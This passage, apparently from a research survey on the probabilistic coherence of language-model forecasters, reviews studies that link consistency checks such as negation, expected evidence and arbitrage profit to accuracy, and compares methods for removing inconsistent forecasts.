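| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The expected-evidence check tests whether the credence in a claim equals the average of the credences conditional on some evidence and on its absence. It is close to the self-trust property, and results on it hardly tracked accuracy in the tests by Paleka and colleagues. They note that a forecaster who always says 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. They also warn that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested only a small selection of forecasters.

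Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger correlation in a narrower domain. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges yield 14 questions, and they asked all 14 for each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average guaranteed profit per share was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models were trained on data from after the test period, which may have included some of the outcomes.

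How the questions were asked strongly affected GPT-OSS-120B's coherence. Adding questions that linked two stocks more than doubled the baseline profit. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, also increased the profit. When the model answered all 14 questions in one session, the incoherence almost disappeared. In separate sessions, it gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation explains little of the conflict.

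*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that language models often fail tests of negation. It also reports that in all three model families it covers, consistency on tests of implication and transitivity often fell as the models got bigger.

Stock prices and elections involve empirical uncertainty. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, comes closer to logical uncertainty, because many of his questions have answers that follow from records in the prompt. A model might see reports from a news source along with the source's track record. In separate sessions, Potash asks for the probability that a claim $X$ is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of $X$ if the source is careful and if it is careless. The answers should satisfy

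$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z),$$

where $z$ runs over the possible kinds of source. On average over 90 items, the two sides differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Among the seven models in the test, Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap on the log-odds scale that Potash uses, more than four times that of GPT-6.1 Sol. When the prompt stated every number and the question was a plain calculation, all seven models were nearly coherent.

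Within every model, larger gaps correlated with larger errors, at between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, though you can't tell from the gap which one. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was incoherent, its direct answer was usually worse than the sum, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the sum was usually worse. Potash also separates gaps that change with the wording of the question from gaps that persist. Averaging several answers would help with the first kind, but for these three models a substantial part of the gap persisted.

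*Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related test of how beliefs change during reasoning. It compares a model's immediate answer with its answer after extended reasoning or new evidence, and measures how well a regression on the first belief predicts the change. The score is positive if reasoning reliably strengthens the model's initial belief. A reasoner with justified trust in her own later beliefs would score 0, since she would already have made any change she could predict.

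These correlations don't show that making a forecaster coherent makes it accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the consistent ones that an arbitrageur would trade towards. The new forecasts were more consistent on the relations used for the correction, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other relations or more accurate.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of removing the conflicts. A GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news searches answered each question along with related ones, such as its negation and a set of rival outcomes. A smaller language model, which they had trained on earlier questions to be accurate and consistent, then read all the forecasts in the group and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts. The test used 1,587 questions.

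| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

One of the two methods that removed every violation made accuracy worse. The nearest consistent forecasts helped only slightly, as the dominance theorem would suggest, since it guarantees a lower total error over the whole group but not on the original question. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the trained model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Similarly, in the solver runs on $t^2$, adjusting the estimates gave a small gain and pooling the values behind them gave a much larger one. Somebody still has to supply the logical relations between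 the questions, and the method handles only three kinds.
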